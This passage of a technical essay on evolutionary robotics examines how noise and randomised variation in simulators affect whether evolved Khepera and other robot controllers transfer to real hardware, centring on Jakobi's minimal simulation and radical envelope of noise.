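Here θᵢ is the angle at which ray i leaves the sensor and dᵢ is the distance it travels before it hits something. The cosine gives most weight to objects straight ahead. The fitted constants were a = 3515.0 and b = −91.4, so a ray's contribution drops to zero at a distance of about 6.2. If the unit is centimetres, a Khepera detects walls only within a distance slightly greater than its own width.

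The wheels were easier to model than those of most robots, because the Khepera corrects its own speed. An onboard routine compares each wheel's actual speed with the commanded speed and adjusts the motor according to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The simulator updated only every tenth of a second, so it approximated the accumulated error by summing the errors from the last five steps. The simulated robot moved most like the real one when the routine's three constants were 3800, 800 and 100, the values the Khepera itself uses. This match is a useful check on the model, since fitted constants in a bad model can end up far from the real ones.

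Light took more work to simulate. The program represented a 60-watt desk lamp as five points, brightest in the middle, and checked which points were visible from each sensor. To add reflected light, it repeated the check from the spots on the walls that each sensor faced. The sensor reading was 55 + 1/√A, where A is the total illumination, so brighter light gave a lower reading.

The model omitted some features of the real Khepera. The robot's eight sensors differ slightly from one another, but the simulated ones were identical. The sensors' infrared and light-measuring modes also interfere with each other, which Jakobi and colleagues had difficulty simulating.

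### Thirty runs at three noise levels

For obstacle avoidance, the arena was a 50 cm square with four cardboard cylinders in it. For light seeking, the robot started at one end of a 110 by 70 cm arena, facing a random direction, with the lamp at the other end. Its score was

F = 1/ΣD²

where D is its distance from the lamp at each time step. Squaring the distance makes time spent far from the lamp expensive, so a robot that heads for it at once scores best.

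Each of the two tasks had three noise levels. At *zero noise*, the simulated sensors and motors had no random variation. *Observed noise* was roughly bell-shaped random variation with the same standard deviation that Jakobi and colleagues had measured on the robot. *Double noise* had twice that standard deviation. They did five runs at each level for each task, thirty in all, and transferred one controller from each run to the robot.

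The researchers themselves then marked each controller out of ten for how closely simulation matched reality. The table gives the mean of each set of five marks, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Task | Zero noise | Observed noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 (4–8) | 8.0 (7–9) | 6.8 (5–8) |
| Light seeking | 5.6 (4–8) | 7.8 (6–10) | 5.4 (2–7) |

Observed noise gave the best results on both tasks. The mean marks across the two tasks were 5.9 with no noise, 7.9 with observed noise and 6.1 with double noise, so double noise did about as badly as none. Ten controllers per noise level is a small sample, but the marks for observed noise were significantly higher than those for each of the other two levels on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks (p < 0.05).

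The marks are a bigger worry than the sample size, because the markers had built the simulator and describe no precaution against knowing which noise level a controller came from. They thought an objective measure might be possible but could not say what it would look like.

Correspondence is also a strict standard. Controllers from the noiseless simulator generally behaved more erratically on the robot than in simulation, while those from the double-noise simulator generally behaved more smoothly or responded less, and both kinds of difference lowered the score. One light seeker evolved under double noise scored 8 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation but only 6 for correspondence, and the stated difference was that it was less noisy on the robot. It might still have satisfied someone who only wanted a robot that finds lamps. The low average for double noise therefore shows that real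 behaviour differed from simulated behaviour, but the real behaviour was only sometimes worse.

Jakobi and colleagues tested each controller repeatedly in simulation and marked its behaviour, and the marks followed a similar pattern. For obstacle avoidance they averaged 4.0 with zero noise, 6.0 with observed noise and 4.8 with double noise. For light seeking the averages were 6.4, 6.8 and 5.8. They attributed this pattern to luck in the fitness evaluations, each of which had two trials. Without noise, a controller can do extremely well from some starting positions and extremely badly from others, and it may get lucky twice. With a lot of noise, the same controller can get very different scores in two identical evaluations. Observed noise lay between these extremes. They thought it was a coincidence that the same noise level gave both the best behaviour and the best correspondence.

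The evolved obstacle avoiders were not very good. The researchers chose a formula meant to make the robot turn both ways, but only two of the fifteen did. Those two got the highest behaviour mark, 8 out of 10, while the others circled, looped or followed walls. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether behaviour survives transfer than of whether evolution in a simulator produces good robots.

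### A robot that turned exactly ninety degrees

Zero noise made one way of exploiting the simulator very easy. A controller for obstacle avoidance drove along a wall, turned exactly 90 degrees at the corner, drove along the next wall, and repeated this around the arena indefinitely. In the noiseless simulator, the same situation always produced the same turn, so the robot never drifted off its route. It also never met anything on the side that its network did not respond to.

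A real Khepera never responds exactly the same way twice. A turn of slightly more or less than 90 degrees put the robot on a different line, and the next turn added another error. The robot soon wandered off its circuit and hit objects on its blind side.

Jakobi and colleagues still called the real behaviour qualitatively similar and gave this controller 5 out of 10 for correspondence. In a sense they were right, because the robot did the same thing at each corner. But the circuit only worked with no errors, and a degree or two was enough to break it. Brooks had worried about the same regularity, though his example was a simulated robot that could not escape from a corner, whereas here the regularity raised the score.

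### A robot that needed the extra noise

The other exploit is less obvious but matters more for deciding how much noise to add. It comes from a light seeker evolved under double noise, which scored 7 out of 10 for its behaviour in simulation and 2 for correspondence, the lowest mark of the thirty.

The network used two light sensors, one on each side, and each drove the wheel on the opposite side. In this well-known design, a light to the left makes the left sensor drive the right wheel, which turns the robot left towards the light. In this controller, however, both sensors were barely lit when the robot faced the lamp directly. The network received its inputs in bands, and in that position the two readings could not both rise above the lowest band, so nothing drove both wheels forward together.

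This hardly mattered in the double-noise simulator, because the noise occasionally pushed both readings up together, which turned both wheels and moved the robot towards the lamp. The real sensors varied too little for this to happen, so the Khepera jittered from side to side, approached the lamp very slowly, and sometimes backed away until it reached the rear wall.

So a controller can depend on noise as well as on its absence. The target-following network on the Sussex gantry had similarly used a faulty, randomly firing neuron to keep the robot turning. A genetic algorithm can exploit random variation that is present in every trial.

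### The first envelope of noise

The Sussex group had earlier suggested that an *envelope of noise* could make up for an imperfect simulator. This meant adding more random variation than anyone had measured on the robot, enough to cover the simulator's errors. Suppose a simulated sensor reads 5 units too high, and the simulator also varies the reading at random by up to 10 units either way. A controller that copes with the variation will probably cope with the error too.

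Doubling the noise, a natural test of this idea, did not improve correspondence. Jakobi and colleagues found some support for the envelope elsewhere in their results, which they called "inconclusive". Their simulator ignored the differences between individual sensors and replaced each sensor's real pattern of noise with a simple bell curve. Controllers evolved with observed noise still transferred well. The noise may have compensated for these omissions, or the omissions may have done no harm. To find out, they would have had to put a known error into the simulator and see whether noise made up for it.

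During the project they never saw a controller whose real behaviour bore no resemblance to its simulated behaviour, although Brooks had considered failure a "near certainty". But they thought the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots, and suggested that Brooks's experience with different machines had influenced his view. They expected careful fitting to become impractical quite quickly as the interactions between robot and surroundings became more complex, and they still wanted evolution on real robots for those cases.

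### Sampling instead of modelling

Nolfi and colleagues had calibrated their simulator differently in *How to Evolve Autonomous Robots* (1994), the first attempt to evolve behaviour for the Khepera in simulation. They recorded real sensor readings and had the simulator look them up instead of calculating them from a formula for infrared light. Their fitness score was close to the one Sussex later used for obstacle avoidance, but included an extra factor for staying away from objects.

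Jakobi and colleagues at Sussex reported that these controllers transferred poorly, but became successful and robust after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot. They suspected that the samples were too far apart, and perhaps that each point had too few readings to show how much the sensors varied. They preferred a continuous formula because it also works in arrangements that nobody has sampled, though it takes more computation.

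Sampling a robot's own sensors captures their quirks, which the Sussex formula left out. In *Evolving mobile robots in simulated and real environments*, Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) argued that sampling can produce an accurate model of a particular robot and its surroundings. They also found that a type of noise they called "conservative" could considerably reduce the loss of performance on the real Khepera. If some loss remained, they continued the evolution on the robot for a few generations and again obtained robust controllers.

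The Sussex and Italian groups therefore both found that adding suitable noise helps. Jakobi and colleagues wanted a simulator good enough for controllers to work on the robot straight away, whereas Miglino and colleagues were prepared to let further evolution on the robot correct the remaining errors.

That last stage can be short. At the pace of Floreano and Mondada's first Khepera run, five generations would take three and a quarter hours. The laboratory still needs to score the robot automatically and keep it powered, but only for an afternoon. A few generations are probably enough to correct a controller that turns slightly too late. They may not be enough for one like the 90-degree circler, which ignores objects on one side and would have to evolve a different strategy.

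### Is too much noise safer than too little?

Designers rarely know exactly how much noise the real robot has, so they need to know whether overestimating or underestimating it does less harm. Grefenstette, Ramsey and Schultz (1990), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, studied this question without a robot several years before the Khepera experiments. In *Learning Sequential Decision Rules Using Simulation Models and Competition*, they trained a simulated plane to dodge a missile.

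The missile starts faster than the plane but loses speed whenever it turns. The plane has six readings, including the missile's distance, bearing, heading and speed, and can only choose how sharply to turn. It gets 1,000 points if it escapes, or 10 points for each second it survived if the missile hits it. The learning program, SAMUEL, was a genetic algorithm that evolved sets of up to 32 if-then rules. It kept 100 rule sets and tested each in 20 encounters per generation.

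Grefenstette and colleagues used one version of the simulation for training and another as a stand-in for reality. The plane's readings of the missile were exact in one version, while in the other each of the four readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of its full range. For the missile's heading that is 36 degrees, so a true heading of 66 degrees might show up as 90. They tried all four combinations of training and testing, and averaged 20 runs of 200 generations for each.

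Rules learned with exact readings did badly once noise was added, but those learned with noise did not do significantly worse without it. Varying the starting conditions had much the same effect. When the missile always started at the same distance and speed, evolution could favor a plan such as waiting three steps and then turning hard right, which would fail against a slower missile. Plans trained on varied starts took longer to learn and did slightly worse against the standard start, but they worked over a much wider range of conditions.

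Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that a simulator should ideally match real conditions, but that if a perfect match is impossible, it should be too irregular rather than too regular. Evolution exploits whatever regularities it finds, so those that exist only in the simulator are dangerous. The same team (Ramsey, Grefenstette and Schultz) addressed the effects of noise differences separately in a conference paper, *Simulation-Assisted Learning by Competition* (1990). Schultz and Grefenstette summarised that work cautiously in *Using a Genetic Algorithm to Learn Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicles* (1992), writing that knowledge learned in simulation "might be applicable to the real world" if the simulation had more noise and more varied conditions than reality.

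They applied the advice to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to cross a minefield. Its sonar readings had ordinary random errors, but the sonar also sometimes missed a mine or reported one that was not there. Missed and false detections are closer to how real sonar fails than small random changes in distance are. However, they were still only beginning to find out whether their behaviours worked outside a simulator.

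The missile experiment is good evidence that training on exact readings works badly. It is weaker evidence that excess noise is harmless, because both worlds were simulations that differed only in the way the researchers had chosen. Averages over 20 runs can also hide an occasional controller that depends on the noise. The Sussex light seeker is a counterexample to the claim that excess noise is harmless, although it was only one of ten controllers evolved under double noise.

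Robotics researchers soon repeated the advice as an established result. In *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* (1998), Lisa Meeden cited both the missile work and the Khepera experiments when she reported that too much noise was better than too little. The Khepera scores don't really support this, because double noise did slightly better than zero noise on one task and slightly worse on the other.

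Meeden's experiment compared two amounts and two kinds of noise. A Khepera had to turn in place to face a light, while the program knocked it off its heading every five steps. The usual model gave each light sensor independent noise, and the new model added noise shared between neighbouring sensors, to imitate the correlated readings of real light sensors.

She evolved controllers for 50 generations in simulation, tested the best one on the robot, and then used it to seed five generations of evolution on the robot. She did this ten times for each combination of noise level and type. These are the average final scores on the robot, on a scale from 0 to 1.

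| Total noise | Partly shared between sensors | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 10 per cent | 0.770 | 0.757 |

The lower noise level gave slightly better scores with both kinds of noise, which Meeden took as a sign that it was closer to reality for this task. The differences are small, and she reports only one of them as statistically significant, the one between shared and independent noise at the 5 per cent level. The scores were measured after the extra evolution on the robot. When the controllers first moved from simulation to the robot, their performance fell sharply with both kinds of noise, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

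Her result suggests that the amount of noise may be the wrong focus. Two simulators with the same total noise can produce different controllers if sensor errors are correlated in one and independent in the other.

### Noise that made evolution faster

In *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* (1998), Seth found that extra noise sped evolution up, whereas varied starts had slowed it down with the missile. He simulated Floreano and Mondada's battery-charging task, for which evolution on the real robot had taken ten days. His noisy simulation produced very fit controllers in about an hour.

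Seth compared a simulator with a lot of noise to one with almost none. The noisy version varied the sensor readings and the robot's movements within each trial. It also changed the sizes of the arena and the charging area, and the general level of the sensor readings, between trials. When the robot hit a wall, the program moved it to a random position nearby and turned it at random. Each controller ran twelve trials.

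Both simulators produced controllers that lasted the maximum time, but the noisy one usually did so in fewer generations. Only the controllers from the noisy simulator worked on a real Khepera. They drove the robot along much the same paths as in simulation, apart from an occasional bump into a wall.

The two groups had found different solutions. Controllers from the quiet simulator drove in straight lines and turned when they reached a wall. In a perfectly predictable arena, this routine happened to take them over the charger often enough. It was similar to the 90-degree circuit in the Sussex experiment. Controllers from the noisy simulator used the light that marked the charging corner. When Seth removed the light, they started to circle as if looking for it, and when he removed the charging area but left the light on, they searched around the place where the charging area had been. The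 quiet-simulator controllers carried on as before in both cases. All six controllers he tested of each type fitted this pattern.

Seth speculated informally that noise made the simple solution, bouncing between walls, score badly from the start, so selection went directly to controllers that used the light. In a quiet arena, he suggested, a population could settle on bouncing and then take a long time to improve. He thought a more specific fitness score might have produced the better behaviour without noise.

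This experiment does not show how much noise is too much. It used only two noise levels, and the lower one was far below the noise of any real robot. Seth planned to compare two levels that were both high enough for transfer, which would have been a more direct test.

### Training in a quieter world

A more recent result seems to contradict this. Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *The Indoor-Training Effect*, found that learning programs sometimes do better in a noisy world if they trained in a quiet one. The name comes from a comparison with tennis, where a player who learns indoors might master the basic strokes more easily and then cope better with wind than someone who learned outside.

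The programs learned to play versions of the video games PacMan, Pong and Breakout by reinforcement learning, which means that they tried actions and adjusted their estimates of how much reward each action brings. Bono and colleagues made a game noisy by changing the probabilities of what happens next. If N is the number of possible states of the game and p is the normal probability of going from state i to state j after some action, the new probability is

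p′ᵢⱼ = (N pᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ) / (N + Σⱼ δᵢⱼ)

where each δ is a random number drawn from a bell curve around zero. The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The practical effect is that the game occasionally jumps to a state that the normal rules do not allow. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones.

One set of programs trained and played in the same noisy game, while the other trained in the normal game and played in the noisy one. Each result was the average of 500 programs trained for 1,000 games. In many cases the programs trained without noise scored higher, at both noise levels and with several learning methods. This also happened when the change was more meaningful than random noise. Programs trained against ordinary PacMan ghosts did better against ghosts that could teleport than programs trained against the teleporting ones.

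Training in the quiet game did not always give better results. Bono and colleagues compared the combinations of state and action that the two sets of programs had tried during training. Training in the quiet game tended to be as good or better when both sets had tried nearly the same combinations, and training in the noisy game tended to be better when they had tried different ones. The correlations were modest, 0.43 for PacMan and 0.26 for Pong, so exploration is at most part of the explanation.

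### Why the results differ

The exploration result makes the contradiction much less serious. The 90-degree circler had never been slightly off its line in simulation, so evolution had never tested what it did there. On the robot, it was off its line almost immediately. Its training and use therefore covered different states, and the PacMan experiment showed that training without noise does badly in that situation. The same problem affected the rules for dodging a missile that always started at the same speed.

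Even without the added noise, PacMan's ghosts moved at random, so a program could not win by memorising one route. The learning methods also added variety by sometimes choosing actions that did not look best. A noiseless robot simulator has neither source of variety, so the robot's starting position determines everything that follows.

Where the noise is added probably matters too. The missile experiment added noise to the readings, so a rule that depended on an exact distance or heading would be wrong on many steps. The PacMan experiment kept the readings exact and added noise to the game's events. A program that knows exactly where the ghosts are can often use the same move whether or not the game may later jump to an unusual state. In that case, noise during training adds little that the program needs to learn and makes it harder to tell good moves from bad ones.

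This last drawback depends on how much testing each controller gets. If trials vary independently, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. With the same variation from trial to trial, the average of two trials in the Sussex experiment would have about 2.4 times as much random error as the average of Seth's twelve, and about 3.2 times as much as that of the 20 encounters in the missile study. Double noise may therefore have given poor results at Sussex partly because two trials were too few for selection to reliably pick out the better controllers. More trials per controller might have improved the behaviour scores but would have made the runs longer, which is why Jakobi and colleagues treated the scores as a measure of how well evolution did for the time it took.

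More trials would not have fixed the light seeker, though. It relied on noise that was present in every double-noise trial, so averaging over a hundred trials would have confirmed its high score. The number of trials also doesn't explain why light seekers from the double-noise simulator corresponded to reality slightly worse than those from the noiseless one, while noisy training did no harm in the missile study. This may be chance, since each group had five controllers and one in the double-noise group failed badly. Without that controller, the double-noise average rises from 5.4 to about 6.3, which is above the zero-noise average.

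None of these experiments raised the noise in small steps while keeping the number of trials fixed and testing every level on a real robot. The evidence that some noise is better than none is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount. On these results, the safest choice is to match the robot's noise and add more only with some protection against controllers that exploit the extra noise. Doubling the standard deviation gives no such protection, because a controller can rely on strong noise that is present in every trial as easily as it can rely on a wall. Jakobi's later, radical version of the envelope provided this protection by varying the unreliable parts of the simulator from one trial to the next.

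## Minimal simulation and the radical envelope of noise

Because the light seeker had come to depend on extra noise, Jakobi concluded in 1997 that randomness protects against a simulator's errors only if controllers cannot rely on the randomness itself. Under his *radical* envelope of noise, the designer models a few interactions between the robot and its surroundings, perhaps crudely, and randomly varies everything else in the simulator from trial to trial. Controllers that score well in every trial should then work on the real robot. Jakobi called this kind of simulator a *minimal simulation*.

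Earlier designers aimed for accuracy, but every simulator leaves something out, and they had no agreed rule for what they could safely omit. Jakobi complained that "our empirically validated simulation might be your unrealistic toy-world". His rule was that a simulator has to be accurate only about what a controller uses.

Parts of a minimal simulation resemble nothing in reality, so comparing real behaviour with simulated behaviour would often make no sense. Jakobi therefore dropped that comparison as his test of transfer.

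### The base set and everything else

Suppose a robot with one forward-facing light sensor has to find a lamp and drive to it. The sensor reads 14 or 15 when it points at the lamp and a whole number from 0 to 13 otherwise. The robot's designer knows these ranges but has not studied how the lower readings vary. The range from 0 to 13 comes from an example of Jakobi's, and the rest of the robot is hypothetical.

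The *base set* consists of the real-world features and processes that the designer picks as sufficient for the behaviour. Here it contains the two ranges of sensor readings and how the wheels move the robot. It leaves out wall texture, ceiling height and the reason one dark corner gives a reading of 5 and another 11.

A program has to return a single number, though, rather than a range from 0 to 13. If the programmer writes 7, every dark direction in the simulator reads exactly 7. This constant reading is an *implementation aspect*, a feature of the simulation that has no counterpart in the base set and is needed only to make the program work. Many implementation aspects get in by accident, like this one. Others are deliberate, as when a designer models the robot properly only in the easily modeled parts of the arena and fills in the rest with arbitrary values.

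One controller turns until the reading exceeds 13 and then drives forward. Another turns until the reading is anything other than 7 and then drives forward. They behave identically in the simulator and get the same score, but on the real robot the second drives towards the first dark patch that gives a reading of 5. The first controller is *base set exclusive*, because it relies on the base set and ignores every implementation aspect.

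The model of the base set will contain errors too. If the robot's left wheel is slightly faster than the simulated one, a controller that lines up with the lamp once and then drives straight will curve past it, but one that turns back whenever the reading falls to 13 or below will still arrive. The second controller is *base set robust*, meaning that it still works when the modelled base set differs somewhat from the real one.

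Jakobi noted that engineers had long used feedback of this kind to cope with inaccuracy, but he did not require it, because some tasks leave enough room for error without it. For example, someone who fires a shotgun at a barn door from five paces can aim a metre off and still hit it.

A controller is *reliably fit* if it scores well in every trial despite the random variation between trials. This is a stricter requirement than a high average. A controller that scores 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 has a higher average (0.85) than one that scores 0.8 in all four trials, but only the second is reliably fit. Jakobi still selected on the average, expecting selection to favor reliable controllers in the long run. The Sussex group's older rule of scoring a controller by its worst trial would have rewarded reliability directly.

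### Why a crude simulator could be enough

Jakobi's argument depends on five premises, of which he left the first largely implicit.

1. The base set is true of the real robot and its surroundings, and is sufficient for the behaviour.
2. A base set exclusive controller uses nothing in the simulator except the model of the base set, so the made-up parts cannot mislead it.
3. A base set robust controller still does its job when the model of the base set is as inaccurate as this one.
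4. If every implementation aspect varies enough from trial to trial, a controller can be reliably fit only by ignoring all of them.
5. If the model of the base set also varies enough from trial to trial, a controller can be reliably fit only by tolerating errors of that size.

Therefore a controller that is reliably fit in such a simulator will work on the real robot.

The second and third premises are true almost by definition. The argument could fail at the first, which is a claim about the designer's knowledge, or at the last two, which are claims about what an evolutionary search will find.

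The two conditions are sufficient for transfer, but a controller that doesn't meet them can still transfer by chance. The controller that looks for any reading other than 7 would work in a real arena where every dark direction happened to read 7. Jakobi argued that such a controller depends on things that may or may not be true of the real world, and is more likely than not to fail.

The premises set no limit on how crude the simulator can be, so a designer can choose the base set, and how to model it, mainly for speed. This was Jakobi's answer to Mataric and Cliff's doubts about simulator speed. He argued that the amount of computation a minimal simulation needs depends only on how complicated the base set is. For example, a robot might pass a row of lamps, each signalling one turn of a maze ahead, and have to remember the whole sequence. Remembering the sequence is much harder than remembering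 one lamp, but the simulator needs no new kind of interaction.

Jakobi thought it was too early to tell whether future robots would need only simple interactions with their surroundings. He drew some encouragement from studies of insects, which often achieve complicated behaviour through such interactions.

### Noise within a trial and variation between trials

Minimal simulations keep observed noise, which is meant to make the simulation realistic by imitating the robot's own variation from moment to moment. Jakobi treated this noise as part of the base set, as one of the facts about the robot that the simulator represents.

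Jakobi used random variation between trials for a different purpose, to make controllers base set robust. For example, the program might make the left wheel 4 per cent too fast for the whole of one trial and 2 per cent too slow for the whole of the next. The range has to be wide enough that a controller which copes with all of it will probably cope with the real wheel, but neither value has to be correct. This variation also covers lasting errors, which were the main weakness in the earlier Sussex argument that networks could treat a simulator's errors as noise.

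Randomising an implementation aspect is more drastic because the aim is to make the aspect useless as a guide, not to cover a plausible range around a true value. For example, the lamp-finding robot's dark readings might all be 2 in one trial, all be 12 in the next, and change constantly in a third.

The amount of moment-to-moment noise should vary between trials, along with the rest of the modelled base set. In trials with little noise, the 1995 light seeker would have jittered in place and lost points.

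### Building a minimal simulation

In a 1997 paper, Jakobi summarised the method in three steps: identify and model the base set, randomise the implementation aspects, and randomise the model of the base set. He expanded these to seven in 1998. The seven steps for the lamp-finding robot are as follows.

1. Define the behaviour precisely, including the conditions in which the robot has to perform it. "Find the lamp" is too vague. The designer has to say how large the arena may be, where the robot may start and whether the room lights may be on.
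2. Identify the base set by separating what is relevant to the behaviour from what isn't. The designer also works out, if possible, how the members of the base set affect one another and respond to the motors.
3. Model how the base set responds to the controller's output. For this robot, that means calculating where the wheels take it. The model has to match reality only while the robot is behaving successfully.
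4. Model enough of how the base set affects the controller's input. Here the program works out whether the sensor points at the lamp and returns a reading from the correct range. There may be several sufficient ways to do this, and the choice limits which strategies can evolve. If the lamp read brighter at close range and the designer left that out, no controller could evolve to slow down as it approached.
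5. Design a fitness test that gives full marks only to controllers that perform the behaviour reliably. Each evaluation needs enough trials to expose a controller to plenty of the variation added in the next two steps.
6. Randomise the implementation aspects from trial to trial, so that controllers cannot be reliably fit unless they ignore them. The program changes how dark readings arise within their range, and changes anything else the designer had to make up, such as the lamp's position at the start.
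7. Randomise the modelled base set from trial to trial, enough to cover its likely errors but not so much that good controllers fail to evolve. The program alters the speed of each wheel, for example.

The sixth step is slightly less demanding in the 1998 version than in the 1997 one, because the designer has to randomise only the implementation aspects that are present while the robot performs the behaviour. A made-up detail that appears only after the robot has crashed can stay fixed, because a successful controller never encounters it.

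### An exploit that works half the time

A simple calculation shows why variation between trials can remove an exploit. Suppose one lamp-finding controller uses a shortcut that works only when the sensor reading in dark directions is 7. It scores 1.0 in those trials and 0 in all others. Another controller finds the lamp without the shortcut, which takes longer, and always scores 0.8.

If the simulator always returns 7, the exploit scores 1.0 and the honest controller scores 0.8. Running more trials does not change the ranking, because the exploit works in every trial.

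Now suppose the program picks 7 or 3 with equal probability at the start of each trial. The exploit's average score falls to 0.5, while the controller that doesn't use it still gets 0.8. The chance that the exploit works in all ten trials is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. With only two trials, as in the 1995 experiments, the chance would be one in four.

The controller that doesn't exploit the simulator's errors scores higher here, even though the simulator is no more accurate than before. If the real dark readings are spread between 0 and 13, a simulator that returns only 3 or 7 still models them poorly.

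Two values are not enough if a controller can detect which one is in use. It could read the sensor at the start, then use one shortcut if the reading is 7 and another if it is 3. It would score 1.0 in every trial and again beat the controller that uses no shortcut. It would also count as reliably fit, although it would fail on a real robot whose dark readings were neither 3 nor 7.

Using more values might not prevent shortcuts. With all fourteen readings from 0 to 13 in use, a controller with a separate shortcut for each would be much harder to evolve, but a controller could instead store the reading at the start and turn until it changes. That one rule works for all fourteen values because the dark reading stays constant within each trial.

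Jakobi's condition that there must be "nothing that all instances of a particular implementation aspect have in common" covers this case. The dark readings have to fluctuate in some trials to break the rule just described, but they should not fluctuate in all of them, because a controller could then come to rely on the fluctuation, as the light seeker did. So the program has to vary how the readings behave as well as their values. Every trial still has dark readings below 14 and lamp readings of 14 or more, which is exactly what the designer put in the base set.

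Jakobi admitted that it might be very difficult in practice to ensure that all the instances have nothing in common. But he argued that if the implementation aspects are unreliable enough, a way of using them is so much harder for evolution to find than a way of ignoring them that the designer can be extremely confident of getting controllers that ignore them. In *Robot Space Exploration by Trial and Error*, Jakobi, Husbands and Smith (1998) similarly required enough variation to make ignoring each implementation aspect "the only practicable evolutionary strategy".

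Which tricks evolution can find in practice depends on the search as well as the simulator. A small network without memory cannot store the first dark reading and compare it with later ones, but a larger network with recurrent connections may be able to, and a longer run gives evolution more time to discover this trick. So variation that is enough for one experiment may be too little for another that uses the same simulator with a more capable controller.

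Another difficulty is that the ability to detect a condition and adjust to it is often desirable, as Brooks had argued. A controller that detects that its left wheel is fast and compensates is robust in the way the seventh step is meant to encourage. One that detects a dark reading of 3 and changes its shortcut is adapting in the same way, but to something that doesn't exist on the real robot. The score does not distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them depends entirely on the designer's division between base set and implementation aspects, together with variation that makes the bad kind of adaptation impractical.

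### How much variation is enough?

In the two-value example, if the favourable value comes up in a fraction p of the trials, the simple exploit averages p, so it scores lower on average than the honest controller whenever p is below 0.8. This calculation requires knowing both controllers' scores in advance, and a designer who knew the exploit that well could program the simulator to prevent it.

Jakobi offered some guidance on how much to vary the base set. Designers usually know roughly how inaccurate their models are and can set the range of variation accordingly. For example, someone who has measured the wheel speeds to within 5 per cent can vary them by a little more than that. Implementation aspects have no true value from which to estimate an error, and Jakobi gave no formula for how much variation is enough.

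Even a range based on measurements covers only the kinds of error that the designer thought to vary. A simulator that varied only the amount of independent noise on each light sensor, even over a wide range, would almost never produce the correlated errors that Meeden described in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*.

A simulation cannot include enough variation to guard against every possible error, because evolution stops producing reliably fit controllers when there is too much. When Jakobi built a minimal simulation of the triangle task for the Sussex gantry, repeated runs failed in this way until he abandoned the original type of network.

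Improving the model's accuracy still helps, because it lets the designer use less variation. A cruder model of the base set needs wider variation to cover its errors, and wider variation makes the search harder. Jakobi acknowledged that a reliably fit controller is much less likely to evolve in a very inaccurate simulator, though he thought that one that did evolve would be as likely to transfer as any other. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, take the more conventional view that more accuracy is always better because it reduces the reality gap. But they too doubt that a simulator will ever be both fast enough for evolution and accurate enough to make transfer easy.

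Too much variation keeps scores low, so the designer can notice the problem before testing on a robot. Too little is harder to detect in simulation, because a controller can score very well there and still fail on the robot. A cautious designer would therefore start with more variation than seems necessary and reduce it only if nothing evolves.

The missing formula also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If a reliably fit controller fails on the real robot, its designer can always say that there was too little variation. Jakobi partly anticipated this by presenting the hypothesis as a method for building simulators, to be judged by whether the resulting controllers transfer, rather than as "a single bold statement of fact". On that reading, experiments with robots test whether a competent designer can find enough variation in practice. They cannot show that enough variation guarantees transfer,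 because "enough" means the amount that makes controllers transfer.

### A substitute that varies the controller

Choosing what to randomise takes work and must be redone for each new robot and task. Stanton, in *Stochastic Ontogenesis in Evolutionary Robotics*, tried to avoid this by adding noise to the controller instead of the simulator. Each time the program built a neural network from its genotype, it changed every connection weight by a small random amount. The same genotype therefore produced a slightly different controller in each trial.

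Stanton evolved controllers for a simulated four-legged robot that had to climb over a wall, some with random changes to their weights and some without, in 20 runs of 5,000 generations for each condition. Friction was constant during evolution. He then tested the controllers with friction that changed at random from trial to trial, as a stand-in for the reality gap. Those evolved with the weight changes did about as well as before, while those evolved without them did significantly worse.

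A controller evolved with the random changes beat one evolved without them in about 75 per cent of comparisons when friction was constant and in 76 per cent when it varied. Most of the advantage in the friction test was therefore already present under constant friction. Stanton did not test any of the controllers on a physical robot.

The technique can replace at most part of the seventh step. A controller that still works after random changes to its weights may also tolerate some errors in the simulator. But if the dark readings are always 7, every version of the controller receives the same value, so changing the weights would remove only shortcuts that need very exact weights.

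### The designer has to know what matters

The most serious objection is to the first premise. A minimal simulation is only as good as its base set, which the designer has to choose before anything has evolved.

If the designer leaves out something the behaviour needs, the mistake is easy to detect because no controller can be reliably fit and the run fails in simulation. Jakobi warned that someone too eager to save computing time could easily make this mistake. The run is wasted, and the designer has to try again with a larger base set.

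Other mistakes remain hidden until transfer. The designer may include something in the base set that is not true of the real robot. If a shiny patch on a real wall gives a reading of 14, a controller that relies on dark readings being below 14 will drive into the wall, even though it is base set exclusive. The designer may also overlook an implementation aspect and leave it fixed. Jakobi called identifying these aspects the most difficult part of making them unreliable, because they can be subtle. One example is the regular clock that the Sussex group had disguised in its 1992 simulator. A designer who overlooked the clock would have left it regular in every trial, and varying other aspects would not have helped.

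The objection also weakens the original case for evolution, which was that the experimenter need not know how a controller might work. To build a minimal simulation, the designer has to know at least one set of interactions sufficient for the behaviour, which is some of the knowledge that evolution was meant to make unnecessary. Designing the controller would still require more knowledge, since evolution finds out how to use those interactions.

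Evolution on real hardware can use any physical effect that helps, including ones nobody has thought of, as it did in Thompson's tone-detecting circuit. A minimal simulation also rules this out, because controllers can rely only on what the designer put in. Jakobi accepted this as a drawback but also saw an advantage, since controllers that cannot use incidental features of one laboratory should perform the task in a more general way. For example, the gantry controllers that chased spots of light on the walls would have scored badly in a minimal simulation that varied such spots at random.

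### Leaving failure out of the model

Jakobi argued that even a sufficient base set need not be too hard to model. Only successful controllers have to transfer, so the simulator has to be accurate only for successful behaviour. His example was a walking robot. Its movement is very hard to predict when its legs collide, or when its belly drags along the ground while its legs push in different directions. A robot that walks properly does none of these things, so the designer can leave out their physics.

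The reply works only if the simulator gives failure a low score. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report that simulated robots with jointed bodies commonly "explode", breaking their own joints and sending the main body off at high speed. Proper walking never involves this, so by Jakobi's reasoning the simulator doesn't have to model it accurately. But if the score rewards speed, evolution will select for it. Jakobi's own walking simulation subtracted points whenever the robot was unstable or touched the ground with its belly.

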